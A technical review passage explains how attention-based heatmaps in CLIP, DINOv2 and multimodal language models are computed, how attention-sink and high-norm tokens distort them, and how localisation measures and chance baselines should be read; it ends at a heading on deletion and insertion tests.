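Suppose the raw "fork" map scores 0.6 on the fork and 0.5 on the plate. The only earlier word is "plate", whose map scores 0.1 on the fork and 0.8 on the plate. The best scaling factor for the "plate" map is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.1² + 0.8²), or about 0.71. Subtracting the scaled map from the "fork" map leaves about 0.53 on the fork and a negative score on the plate, which is set to zero. A filter then removes isolated specks.

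On COCO photographs with the model Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM reached a mean IoU of 27.4 for named objects. The raw map reached 21.2, attention weights 8.2 and rollout 5.7. The attention baseline did not use specially selected localisation heads, so these results don't show that TAM would beat them.

No later layer uses the final vectors at the image positions, so the model's answer doesn't depend on them. The same is true of CLIP's final patch tokens. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) still treats the cleaned map computed from these vectors as showing where the model grounds each word. Li and colleagues describe their measures as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness.

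In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a map closer to the computation behind the answer. They add up each image token's direct contribution to the next word's score through every attention head, much as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP. When they deleted each map's top-ranked 30% of pixels, a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, kept 50% of its normalised score with their map, 73% with TAM and 74% with raw attention. When they instead restored pixels to a blank image, TAM did much better than raw attention.

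### Separate phrases, object parts and long reasoning

A fixed set of heads may not suit every phrase. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Park and Han, 2026) ranks heads separately for each noun phrase, by how much they attend to the image and how compact that attention is. The method first suppresses attention sinks, then combines the best maps, giving higher-ranked heads more weight. This may avoid some of the errors that Kang and colleagues found when they chose heads anew for each photograph. Park and Han report that localisation remained stable as prompts grew from three to ten elements, but their reference outlines came from another model and they did not aim to establish absolute accuracy.

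Parts of objects are harder to locate than whole objects. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (Jhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coordinates Molmo-7B wrote fell on the right object 85.4% of the time but on the right part only 48.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.8% and 40.7%. Attention maps also have trouble with small parts, since a knife's handle may cover only a few patches. Jhang and colleagues also suspect that the last token doesn't always capture a whole request such as "Point to the handle of the knife."

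They therefore train one small network to build a better query from all the text tokens and another to turn the resulting map into a finer heatmap. The language model stays unchanged. But because the new query is learned from outlined parts, the heatmap shows what the trained networks can extract from the model rather than where the model's own attention went.

Long reasoning makes the choice of text token harder, since a model may write hundreds of words before it answers. Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClueTracer*, found that attention can drift to things that have nothing to do with the question. Their method weights each step's attention to the image by the same step's attention to the key words of the question:

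score(patch) = Σ over steps (attention to key question words × attention to patch)

Suppose the question is whether a batter is wearing a helmet. At one step, the model gives 0.3 of its attention to the key words, 0.2 to the batter and 0.01 to the crowd. At another, it gives 0.02 to the key words, nothing to the batter and 0.3 to the crowd. Adding up the image attention from both steps would favour the crowd, by 0.31 to 0.20. Multiplying each step's image attention by its attention to the key words before adding gives 0.06 for the batter and 0.009 for the crowd. Giving the highlighted regions back to R1-OneVision as close-ups raised its average accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of errors about images, from 35.4% to 49.2%.

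Gong and colleagues trace the path from the image through the written reasoning to the answer by multiplying the attention weights for the two stages. This deliberately leaves out anything the answer takes directly from the image, so a faint map may mean that the model bypassed its written reasoning, not that it ignored the image.

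## Patches that draw attention whatever the text says

A heatmap for "duck" may show high attention on the duck and on several patches of empty sky, and the same sky patches may still show high attention when the user changes the word to "lake". Such patches are common in attention maps from vision transformers and multimodal language models. They make the rest of the map hard to read, because software that scales the colours to the highest value leaves the duck nearly as dark as the background.

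Researchers have linked the spots to two properties of tokens. A high-norm token is a patch token whose output vector is far longer than the others in the same model. A sink token gets a lot of attention whatever the text says and adds little to the output. Many tokens have both properties, but some have only one, and the effect of removing a token depends on which it has.

### What high-norm tokens contain

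In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the bright spots to tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). They mainly studied DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions. In its largest version, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but the 2.37% that produced the spots had norms above 150. They saw similar spots in OpenCLIP and in DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, but not in the original DINO.

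The high-norm tokens appeared mostly in plain areas. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer and found that the patches that later became high-norm were unusually similar to their neighbours. A patch of sky surrounded by sky adds little information, so the model loses little by overwriting its token. They suggest that large, well-trained models learn to recognise such patches and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

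To test this, they trained linear models to extract different kinds of information from a single token. The table shows the results for the largest DINOv2 model.

| Task | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Rebuild the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Name the ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
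| Name the bird species (% correct) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Name the car model (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The high-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did, and more about the whole picture. Their advantage in whole-picture information was small on ImageNet but very large for birds and cars. A token from a patch of sky can therefore contain enough information to identify a bird elsewhere in the photograph. If the CLS token attends to that patch, the attention map correctly shows the position it drew on, but a viewer may be wrong to conclude that the model was using information about the sky.

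### What registers change

If models use plain patches as storage, extra tokens might replace them. Darcet and colleagues added learnable tokens called registers to the input sequence, retrained the models and discarded the registers at the output. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three models. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2, though they used four in their main experiments.

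The registers did little harm to the models' other abilities and sometimes improved them. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The largest gains were with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. With DINOv2, it located the object correctly in 55.4% of VOC 2007 photographs, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, the figure fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the spots doesn't guarantee better localisation. Newer encoders have since adopted registers. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv3's developers chose them after testing two alternatives.

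### Where the account does not fit

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiments on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but not the link between high-norm tokens and model size. The small OpenCLIP-B had at least as many of these tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and a small DeiT-III model had them too.

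The high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B also held information about the whole image. A classifier given one of them named the correct ImageNet class 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary patch token. The evidence that high-norm tokens had lost local information was mixed. They were much worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels. They were slightly better for predicting the exact position (8.2% correct against 6.8%), but the wrong guesses were further off.

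In their reproduction, Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a patch in DINOv2-L can dominate the attention map without having a high norm at the output, although the original study treated these two properties as one. They call such a patch a high-attention token. A map of attention weights can therefore disagree with a map of token norms, and someone who checks only one of them for artefacts may miss some.

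Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, argue instead that high-norm tokens mainly hold texture and background. When they disabled the most active features in these tokens, the similarity between the model's original and altered representations fell by only 0.31%. This is weak evidence against the storage account because they used DINOv2-S, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true outliers. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, a rule that selects tokens even if none is unusual.

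### Moving the spots without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network in layer 6. Strong attention to the high-norm tokens appears after that. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the affected patches. The researchers call such neurons register neurons, and find them by averaging each neuron's activity at high-norm positions over many images.

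They then edited these neurons while the model processed an image. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen token and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm and the attention both moved to the chosen token. They could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect.

To clear the high norms from the image patches, they moved them to a blank token added to the input. This test-time register needs no training. It left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3% and raised the mean IoU of its raw attention maps from 34.7 to 40.0, though the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. In DINOv2, it gave the object-discovery method LOST most of the benefit of trained registers.

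The edit shows that a small group of neurons determines where the spots appear, and that the extra attention follows the high norm. It doesn't explain why training produces such neurons. Jiang and colleagues did not study how attention layers or position vectors might contribute, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also consider the cause an open question. Jiang and colleagues' work may, however, help explain the puzzle in DINOv2-L. They found that the norms of its highest-norm patch tokens fall in the last layer, where the reproduction measured them. A token could therefore have had a high norm earlier and still attract attention at the end.

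Another experiment supports the claim that these tokens lose their local content. CLIP can misidentify an object that has the name of something else written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the share of photographs that fooled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with its average colour reduced the share to 7.6%.

### The same patches for every word

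A user can find these patches in a multimodal language model by changing the word and seeing which spots stay bright in the attention map. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *See What You Are Told*. The same irrelevant patches were bright in the maps for "knife" and "cup".

The tokens at these patches had extreme values in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The start-of-text marker, a well-known sink in language models, has its extreme values in the same two dimensions, and so does LLaVA's base language model. Kang and colleagues therefore call an image token a visual sink if its value in either dimension is at least 20 times the root mean square of the token's values. By this definition, sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last. In VOC photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

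To test whether LLaVA needed the sinks, Kang and colleagues blocked its text tokens from attending to them. As a control, they instead blocked random image tokens, matching the number of sinks in each layer. They measured performance on POPE, a set of 27,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Blocking the sinks barely changed performance, while blocking random tokens lowered it substantially. Kang and colleagues warn that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The control was also imperfect because the random tokens changed from layer to layer.

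Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, ran a related test on newer models, using questions about small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question asked about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly. They changed the sinks' keys to make them attract less attention, rather than blocking the sinks. The table shows the four models that have strong sinks and let every layer attend to the whole prompt.

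| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brightest patch on the object before | Brightest patch on the object after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 73% | 0% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71% | 68% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 16% |

The maps changed far more than the answers did. The object received no more attention than before. It became the brightest place more often only because the sinks lost attention, mainly to a sink in the text.

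### Why a large weight can add little

A sink can receive a lot of attention but add little to the output, because each attention weight multiplies a value vector and sinks often have short ones. Suppose a sink in the sky has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1. It adds a vector of length 0.05. A patch on the duck with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.1, twice as long.

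*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring a token's contribution by

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. In the four models in the table, Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held between 29% and 77% of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. A heatmap of these contributions would make such sinks much fainter. It still wouldn't show whether a contribution supported or opposed the answer, because a vector's length says nothing about its direction.

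A sink can also limit a head's effect on the rest of the model without adding anything itself, because the head's attention weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink with a value vector of length zero and 0.1 to a duck patch with a value vector of length 1. The head then adds a vector of length 0.1. If the sink is blocked and there are no other tokens, the duck patch receives all the weight and the head adds a vector of length 1.

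This may explain why removing visual sinks is harmless in only some models. In the four models above, a text sink can take up the freed attention. Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only to nearby tokens and often can't reach the text sink, so image sinks take its place. These image sinks also have value vectors of ordinary length. When Zhang and colleagues made the same edit to Gemma-4, its predictions changed much more than those of the other models, and the map remained cluttered.

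### When removing bright patches does harm

Hiding the bright patches in the finished figure makes it cleaner without changing the model, but removing them from the computation can change the model's answers. When Jiang and colleagues set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero without providing a replacement token, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from test-time registers over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

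A fixed vector can't contain information about the current photograph, so the accuracy OpenCLIP lost must have depended mainly on having somewhere to send surplus attention, not on whole-image information in the high-norm tokens. The CLS token may already have contained the information needed for this task.

The stored information matters more in some multimodal models. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sinks that arise in LLaVA's language model from high-norm tokens that the language model receives from the image encoder. Each picture usually has three to five of these inherited tokens, and each receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. Their extreme values are in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two that Kang and colleagues used to identify sinks, so the POPE experiment may have left many inherited tokens in place.

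Luo and colleagues used the language model to convert image tokens into words. In 300 cat pictures, the inherited tokens produced many more cat-related words than the ordinary tokens. They also tested the model on 600 questions, with either only the inherited tokens or only the ordinary ones as visual input. With the inherited tokens alone, the model did well on questions about the overall picture. Removing them improved its results on questions about details. Deleting these tokens might therefore help a model read a small sign but make it worse at recognising what kind of place a photograph shows.

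The effect also depends on the layer where the change is made. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking such tokens in the final layer of CLIP slightly improved its ImageNet accuracy. By then, the other tokens have already gathered information over many layers. The edit to OpenCLIP's register neurons acted earlier, removing the high norms from the middle of the network onwards.

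### Checking a suspicious spot

The first check is to swap the word, as with the CLIP methods, while keeping the image, layer and head the same. A spot that stays equally bright for every word probably doesn't depend on the text. This test is useless for raw CLS attention in CLIP, which never depends on the text. In multimodal models, the result also depends on the layer. *SAGE* (2026) found nearly the same bright regions for every prompt in the early and final layers, while those in the middle layers changed with the prompt. A CLIP similarity map can also have fixed specks caused by features shared across words, so a fixed spot alone doesn't prove that a token is a sink.

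The next step is to plot the norms of the patch tokens at several layers, as a grid and as a histogram. A separate group of tokens with very large norms at the bright spots suggests that these are high-norm tokens. No single threshold suits every model; the studies above used 150 for the largest DINOv2, 100 for LLaVA's image encoder and 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Norms are less reliable inside a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that norms missed sinks in some model families, while comparing the direction of each image token's key with that of the text sink's key worked in all seven models with strong sinks. If a patch has an ordinary norm but receives high attention, measuring its value-weighted contribution shows whether it adds much at that step.

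The next step is to mask the suspected patches inside the model and, separately, the same number of random patches. If masking the suspected patches changes the answer much less than masking random ones, they are probably sinks. If it changes the answer substantially, they should stay in the map. Brightness alone is not enough to select patches for masking. In InternVL3-8B, which has few sinks, the brightest patch was on the object in 59% of the photographs, so masking it would often remove evidence relevant to the question.

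Masking a sink also doesn't correct the rest of the map. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) points out that changing only a sink's score leaves the ratios between the other tokens' weights the same, so the remaining patches become brighter but keep their order within that attention step. The paper also found that ordinary tokens' keys partly point along or against the sink's key, which raises or lowers their attention. Some of this distortion can remain after the sink is masked.

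A final check is to compare the map with one from a model that has registers. DINOv2 is available with and without trained registers, but the two versions have different weights, so the cleaner map applies only to the version it came from. Adding a register at test time keeps the original weights, so the comparison is closer. Jiang and colleagues added one to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, and the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. With the spots gone, the map for a question about the "man closest to us" showed that the model had located the wrong man.

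## Testing whether the heatmap finds the named thing

Researchers test localisation by comparing heatmaps with outlines that people have drawn around the named things. The resulting score also depends on how software scales and thresholds the heatmap's values, and on how much of the picture the object fills. If a heatmap that didn't depend on the word would have scored just as high, a high score isn't evidence that the heatmap responded to the word.

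### How display choices change a heatmap

Software usually enlarges the 14 by 14 grid of patch scores by interpolating between patch centres. This gives each coloured region a smooth edge that can look like the object's outline, but interpolation adds no information about what lies within a patch.

This matters most for small objects. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the highest point of a map enlarged in this way lies at the centre of a grid cell, so it can miss an object that falls between two centres. They estimate that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction, which is 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid. They tested the idea on brain scans, using a convolutional network whose last layer had an 8 by 8 grid. Pituitary tumours covered 0.90 cells on average, and the peak fell on the tumour in 7.3% of scans. Adding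 a layer with a 30 by 30 grid raised this to 27.7%.

Scaling a heatmap can make an absent object look present. Plotting software often applies min-max scaling, which subtracts the map's lowest score from every score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Suppose a photograph shows a dog but no violin, and four of its patches have the raw scores below.

| Patch | "dog", raw | "violin", raw | "dog", own scale | "violin", own scale | "dog", shared scale | "violin", shared scale |
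|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.172 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.174 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.176 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

When each map has its own scale, both peak at 1, and the violin map has more colour than the dog map. On a shared scale from 0.17 to 0.31, the violin map is almost entirely blue. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a real case in which min-max scaled maps from existing CLIP methods have clear peaks for "car" in a picture without a car.

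It is therefore best to keep the raw scores, draw the maps for all concepts on one scale and print the values at its ends. Transforming the scores does little harm if the transformation is the same everywhere. When Ye and colleagues applied one fixed curve to every score before combining their enlarged windows, average precision on small VOC objects hardly changed (64.03 against 63.99), whereas rescaling each window separately caused a large drop.

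The colour scale can also mislead. A scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red has visible boundaries between hues, and these can look like the edges of an object where the scores change only gradually. A scale that runs from dark to light in one hue avoids this.

### Deciding that something is not there

Even with a shared scale, a user needs a cut-off to decide whether the violin is present, because some words may have fairly high similarity to almost any photograph. The cut-off has to be set on photographs whose contents are known. One way is to record the highest raw score for each pair of photograph and phrase, choose the cut-off that accepts 90% of the phrases naming something present, and check it on new photographs. This won't work with scores that are normalized with a softmax to add up to 1 across a list of words, as in ConceptAttention.

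Nautiyal and colleagues tried such a rule on gRefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions that may match one object, several or none. They used the highest score in a Grad-ECLIP map. In the tests, this score was higher for a present description than for an absent one 68% of the time for people and 75% for objects, where chance is 50%. A cut-off can become much less reliable on new pictures. Theirs kept at least 90% of the present descriptions in the calibration data, but only 71% for people and 85% for objects in the tests. It rejected 57% of the absent descriptions for people and 52% for objects.

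Their own method, PROVE, trains a small network on top of CLIP. For each image patch, the network estimates the evidence for and against the patch belonging to the described thing. If no patch has much evidence either way, the method treats the thing as absent. When the described thing was in the image, PROVE accepted 93% of descriptions of people and 87% of descriptions of objects. When it was absent, PROVE rejected about two-thirds of the descriptions. Without the part of training that taught it about absent things, the network located present things just as well but detected absence barely better than chance. A method can therefore locate present objects well and still fail to recognise when nothing matches.

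### Thresholds

A threshold turns a heatmap into an outline. Helbling and colleagues mark every patch that scores above the map's mean. In the example, this rule marks one patch for "dog" and two for "violin". Any rule based on a map's own mean will mark something unless all the scores are equal.

The best threshold varies with the model and the dataset, according to *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024). Choosing the threshold by comparing heatmaps with the true boxes overestimates how well a method would do in practice, where no boxes exist. Automatic rules for choosing it tend to underestimate the method's performance.

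Such tuning can create the appearance of progress. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examined methods that train models to locate objects using only labels for whole images. But researchers had been using location labels to choose the settings. Under a common protocol, the five most recent methods were not much better than class activation mapping, the original method. They also did worse than a simple model trained directly on the location labels used for tuning.

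### Four measures and their chance levels

The pointing game measures how often a heatmap's highest point falls inside the named object's outline. If the object fills 40% of the image, a randomly placed peak will land inside it 40% of the time.

The mass inside the outline is the sum of the scores on the object divided by the sum of all scores in the map. This measure uses the whole map, but it depends on which value counts as zero. If the dog in the example occupies only the fourth patch, 35% of the mass is on the dog with raw scores and 81% after min-max scaling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also divide the mass by the share of the image that the object fills, and call the result lift. A uniform map has a lift of 1. The highest possible lift for an object that fills 40% of the image is 2.5.

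IoU compares the thresholded map with the outline. If the object fills a share *a* of the image and the map marks a random share *p*, the expected IoU is roughly

pa / (p + a − pa)

Marking the whole image gives an IoU of *a*, which is more than a random region of the object's own size would get.

Average precision needs no threshold. Software ranks the pixels by score, highest first. At each pixel that belongs to the object, it computes the share of pixels so far that were on the object. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If an object covers two of four pixels and they rank first and third, the result is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Only the order matters, so min-max scaling of a single map doesn't change the result.

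The table gives the scores, in percent, that maps with no information would get for a large and a small object.

| Measure | Map with no information | Object fills 40% | Object fills 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | peak at a random place | 40 | 2 |
| Mass inside the outline | equal scores everywhere | 40 | 2 |
| IoU | random region of the object's size | 25 | 1 |
| IoU | whole image marked | 40 | 2 |
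| Average precision | pixels in random order | 40 | 2 |

Comparing a result with its chance level can change how good it looks. In the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Grad-CAM's peak fell on the object in 89% of VOC photographs and on the tumour in 20% of brain scans. The boxes around the VOC objects filled 44.4% of the image on average, and the tumours filled 3.3%, so the first result is about twice the chance level and the second is about six times. In the small-object tests by Ye and colleagues, every object filled less than 5% of the picture. Two methods had average precisions of 3.4 and 3.7 on ADE20K, which may be no better than a random order.

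The best map can also depend on the measure. On the VOC photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method put its peak inside the object more often than a variant called Grad-CAM++ (94.7% against 88.2%), but had a much lower IoU (26.1 against 42.8). To compute IoU, they marked every pixel above half the map's maximum, so a diffuse map covered more of a large box than a concentrated one. For objects covering less than 10% of the image, their method had the highest IoU.

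*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure called Compact IoU, which divides the overlap by only the area the heatmap marks. On photographs with outlined attributes such as horns, its method scored slightly below an earlier one on IoU (16.2 against 17.1) but above it on Compact IoU (44.6 against 39.3). Compact IoU has the opposite weakness, since a heatmap that marks a single patch inside a large object gets a perfect score.

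### What ImageNet-Segmentation tests

ImageNet-Segmentation is a common benchmark for heatmaps. It has 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, with the objects outlined. Most show one central object. In their comparison, Helbling and colleagues give each method that accepts text the correct class in advance. The table shows the mean IoU for some of the methods.

| Method | Model | Word affects the map | Mean IoU |
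|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | yes | 71.04 |
| DINO attention | DINO | no | 69.44 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | yes | 64.56 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | CLIP | yes | 61.95 |
| Rollout | CLIP | no | 55.42 |
| Split by head and patch | CLIP | yes | 54.50 |
| Raw attention | CLIP | no | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | yes | 40.82 |

DINO was trained only on images and takes no text input, but its attention maps score higher than every CLIP method in the comparison and come within two points of ConceptAttention. Among the CLIP methods, rollout scores higher than the split by head and patch, and raw attention scores higher than Grad-CAM.

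The word always names the main object in this benchmark, so a method can score well by finding whatever stands out in the photograph. The benchmark therefore hardly tests whether the word had any effect. This doesn't mean that ConceptAttention ignores the word. Helbling and colleagues chose the benchmark partly because it allows comparisons with methods that cannot produce a separate map for each class, and they also tested ConceptAttention on photographs with several classes.

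The near tie with DINO is also partly specific to these photographs. On 930 VOC photographs that each contained a single class, ConceptAttention scored 76.45 and DINO 64.33. ConceptAttention's outlines were evidently better, but with only one class per photograph, this test doesn't give much evidence about whether the heatmap depends on the word either.

Segmentation tests often average the IoU of the object with that of the background. If this one does, marking a random half of the pixels would score about 32 or 33 for any object that fills 30% to 50% of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the lowest-ranked method, scored 32.89 and labelled 51% of the pixels correctly, so it may have done no better than chance.

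### Controls for position and size

A map can also score well on central objects without using the photograph at all. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) describes a baseline that gives every image the same heatmap, brightest in the middle:

C(i, j) = exp(−((i − c)² + (j − c)²) / 2σ²)

where *c* is the centre and σ is a quarter of the image's width. For an image 224 pixels wide, the score falls from 1 at the centre to 0.61 at a distance of 56 pixels and to about 0.02 in the corners. A threshold of 0.5 turns this into a disc that covers about 27% of the image. A study that uses mostly central objects should report the score of this map next to its own.

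Another control keeps the heatmap and changes the outline. If a map scores 60 against its own photograph's outline and 50 against outlines from other photographs in the collection, most of its score comes from where objects usually appear. Moving the outline to random places in the same photograph tests whether the map scores well simply because the object is large. The TextVQA test of relative attention used a control of this second kind.

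### Swapping words and describing similar things

The most direct way to test whether a heatmap depends on the word is to use photographs with two outlined objects, such as a duck and a dog, and make one map for each word. If the word has no effect, both maps peak in the same place, which can be correct for at most one of the objects. The method therefore can't score above 50% in the pointing game, however large or central the objects are. Measuring how much of the "duck" map falls on the dog shows whether the method confuses the two. LeGrad's OpenImagesV7 test used the same principle, which helps explain why raw attention did so badly there.

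Descriptions such as "person on left" are harder still, because the heatmap has to separate things of the same kind. Nautiyal and colleagues compared CLIP methods on descriptions of people from gRefCOCO and on phrases from Flickr30k Entities. The figures are the percentage of heatmap peaks that fell on the right region.

| Method | People in gRefCOCO | Flickr30k Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 55.2 | 82.0 |
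| CLIP Surgery | 49.5 | 82.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.2 | 40.0 |
| Rollout | 12.4 | 23.8 |
| PROVE | 85.5 | 76.4 |

Differences in region size may explain part of the gap between the two collections. PROVE was trained on other gRefCOCO examples, while the other four methods had no training on outlined regions. A version of PROVE without the evidence estimates did just as well, so the training explains PROVE's lead on gRefCOCO. On Flickr30k Entities, which PROVE was not trained on, its peaks were less accurate than those of Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery.

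### Absent things, attributes and relations

The usual measures compare a heatmap with the object's outline, so they can't score a map for something that isn't in the image. Nautiyal and colleagues therefore left descriptions of absent things out of their localisation scores and tested them separately. Another option is to score the absent word's map against the object that is in the image. Bilgiç et al. did this and found that a wrong word lowered DAAM's score only slightly.

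*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) tested this on photographs of a bird, the indigo bunting. For "a blue-gray body", which the bird has, the heatmap's peak fell within the bird's outline in 96.7% of the photographs. For "a red face", which it lacks, the heatmap was close to zero. This is the right pattern, but it comes from one pair of attributes in one species. The outlines also enclosed the whole bird, so a peak on the tail would have counted as correct for the body.

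Heatmaps often fail on phrases that combine attributes. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) tested CLIP with the phrase "a green square" and a picture that contained a red square and a green circle but no green square. The heatmap marked both shapes, each of which matched half of the phrase. Heatmaps can also fail on relations between objects. For a photograph of a dog and a flower pot, the map for "a dog" concentrated on the snout, paws and face, while the map for "a dog behind a pot" scattered over the dog, the pot and the background. These single examples show that the failures occur, but not how often.

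Zhao and colleagues got mixed results with Grad-ECLIP. "Toy" highlighted all three toys in a picture, and adding a colour narrowed the map to the right toy. "Young horse" strengthened the highlight on the young horse but left the other horses highlighted. None of the horses in that picture was white, and the word "white" on its own highlighted nothing. Mapping each word separately can therefore reveal a missing attribute that the map for the whole phrase doesn't show.

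A careful test would use pictures in which each word in the phrase also describes another object. For "green square", the picture should contain a green square, a red square and a green circle of similar size. A map that responds to only one of the words will then also mark the red square or the green circle.

Small objects need separate results because large ones can dominate an average. Ye and colleagues grouped VOC objects by size and tested their own method, which describes each category with five example photographs, with the object outlined, instead of a word. For objects covering less than 1% of the image, average precision was 19.7 when the method used the whole image and 45.9 when it enlarged nine overlapping windows of the image. Both tests used the same model and category descriptions, so much of the difficulty came from having too few patches on the object.

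### When a trained segmenter is the better tool

If you only need to know where the ducks are, a model trained to outline whatever a phrase names will often work better. One of the main ones is Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). It takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object separately, so it can also count them. But a heatmap usually merges neighbouring objects into one region.

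SAM 3 explicitly handles phrases that name nothing in the image. Image tokens first take in information from the phrase through cross-attention. Learned vectors called object queries then propose individual objects, while a separate presence token estimates whether the named thing is there at all. Each proposal's final score is its own score multiplied by the presence score. If a patch of lawn matches "violin" with a score of 0.9 but the presence score is 0.02, the final score is 0.018, far below the 0.5 threshold used in the main tests.

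The training data include 5.2 million images with carefully checked outlines and 4 million different phrases. They also include hard negatives, which are phrases for absent things that the model might easily find by mistake. Carion and colleagues tested the effect of adding 30 hard negatives per image in an experiment with shorter training. The model's score for outlining present things barely changed (62.4 without them, 62.8 with them), but its score for recognising whether a thing was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

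The main measure multiplies these two scores, so a model cannot do well by outlining something for every phrase. On the benchmark's most carefully annotated part, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. *TAG* (2026), which adapts SAM 3 to label every pixel of an image, also uses the presence score to suppress categories that are probably absent. Meta's later *SAM 3.1* mainly improves how the model tracks several objects at once in video.

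SAM 3 is much weaker on long descriptions, which Carion and colleagues did not design it to handle. *LLMSeg* (2026) compares SAM 3's results on referring expressions when it receives the description directly and when a multimodal language model writes shorter queries for it and checks the outlines. In one set of eight tests, SAM 3 scored between 28.0 and 40.9 alone and between 67.1 and 76.7 with the language model Gemma-4-31B.

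Unfamiliar kinds of image are another weakness. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), SAM 3 scored only 22.73 on aerial photographs with text prompts alone, though another segmenter, YOLOE, scored about 3. Telling SAM 3 which classes were present raised its score only to 24.15, so the main problem was finding the objects. Drawing a box around an example helped far more.

A heatmap is still the right choice for studying what a particular model has learned, because an outline from SAM 3 contains no information about how CLIP or Flux represents a duck. SAM 3's outlines can help test those models' heatmaps on a user's own photographs once a person has corrected any mistakes. Otherwise, the test will penalize a heatmap for correctly finding a duck that SAM 3 missed.

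## Testing whether the highlighted region drove the output

A heatmap for "waterbird" can fit the bird exactly even if the model recognised the picture by its lake. Testing whether the model relied on the highlighted region therefore requires changing part of the image or the model and measuring how the output changes.

### Deletion, insertion and occlusion

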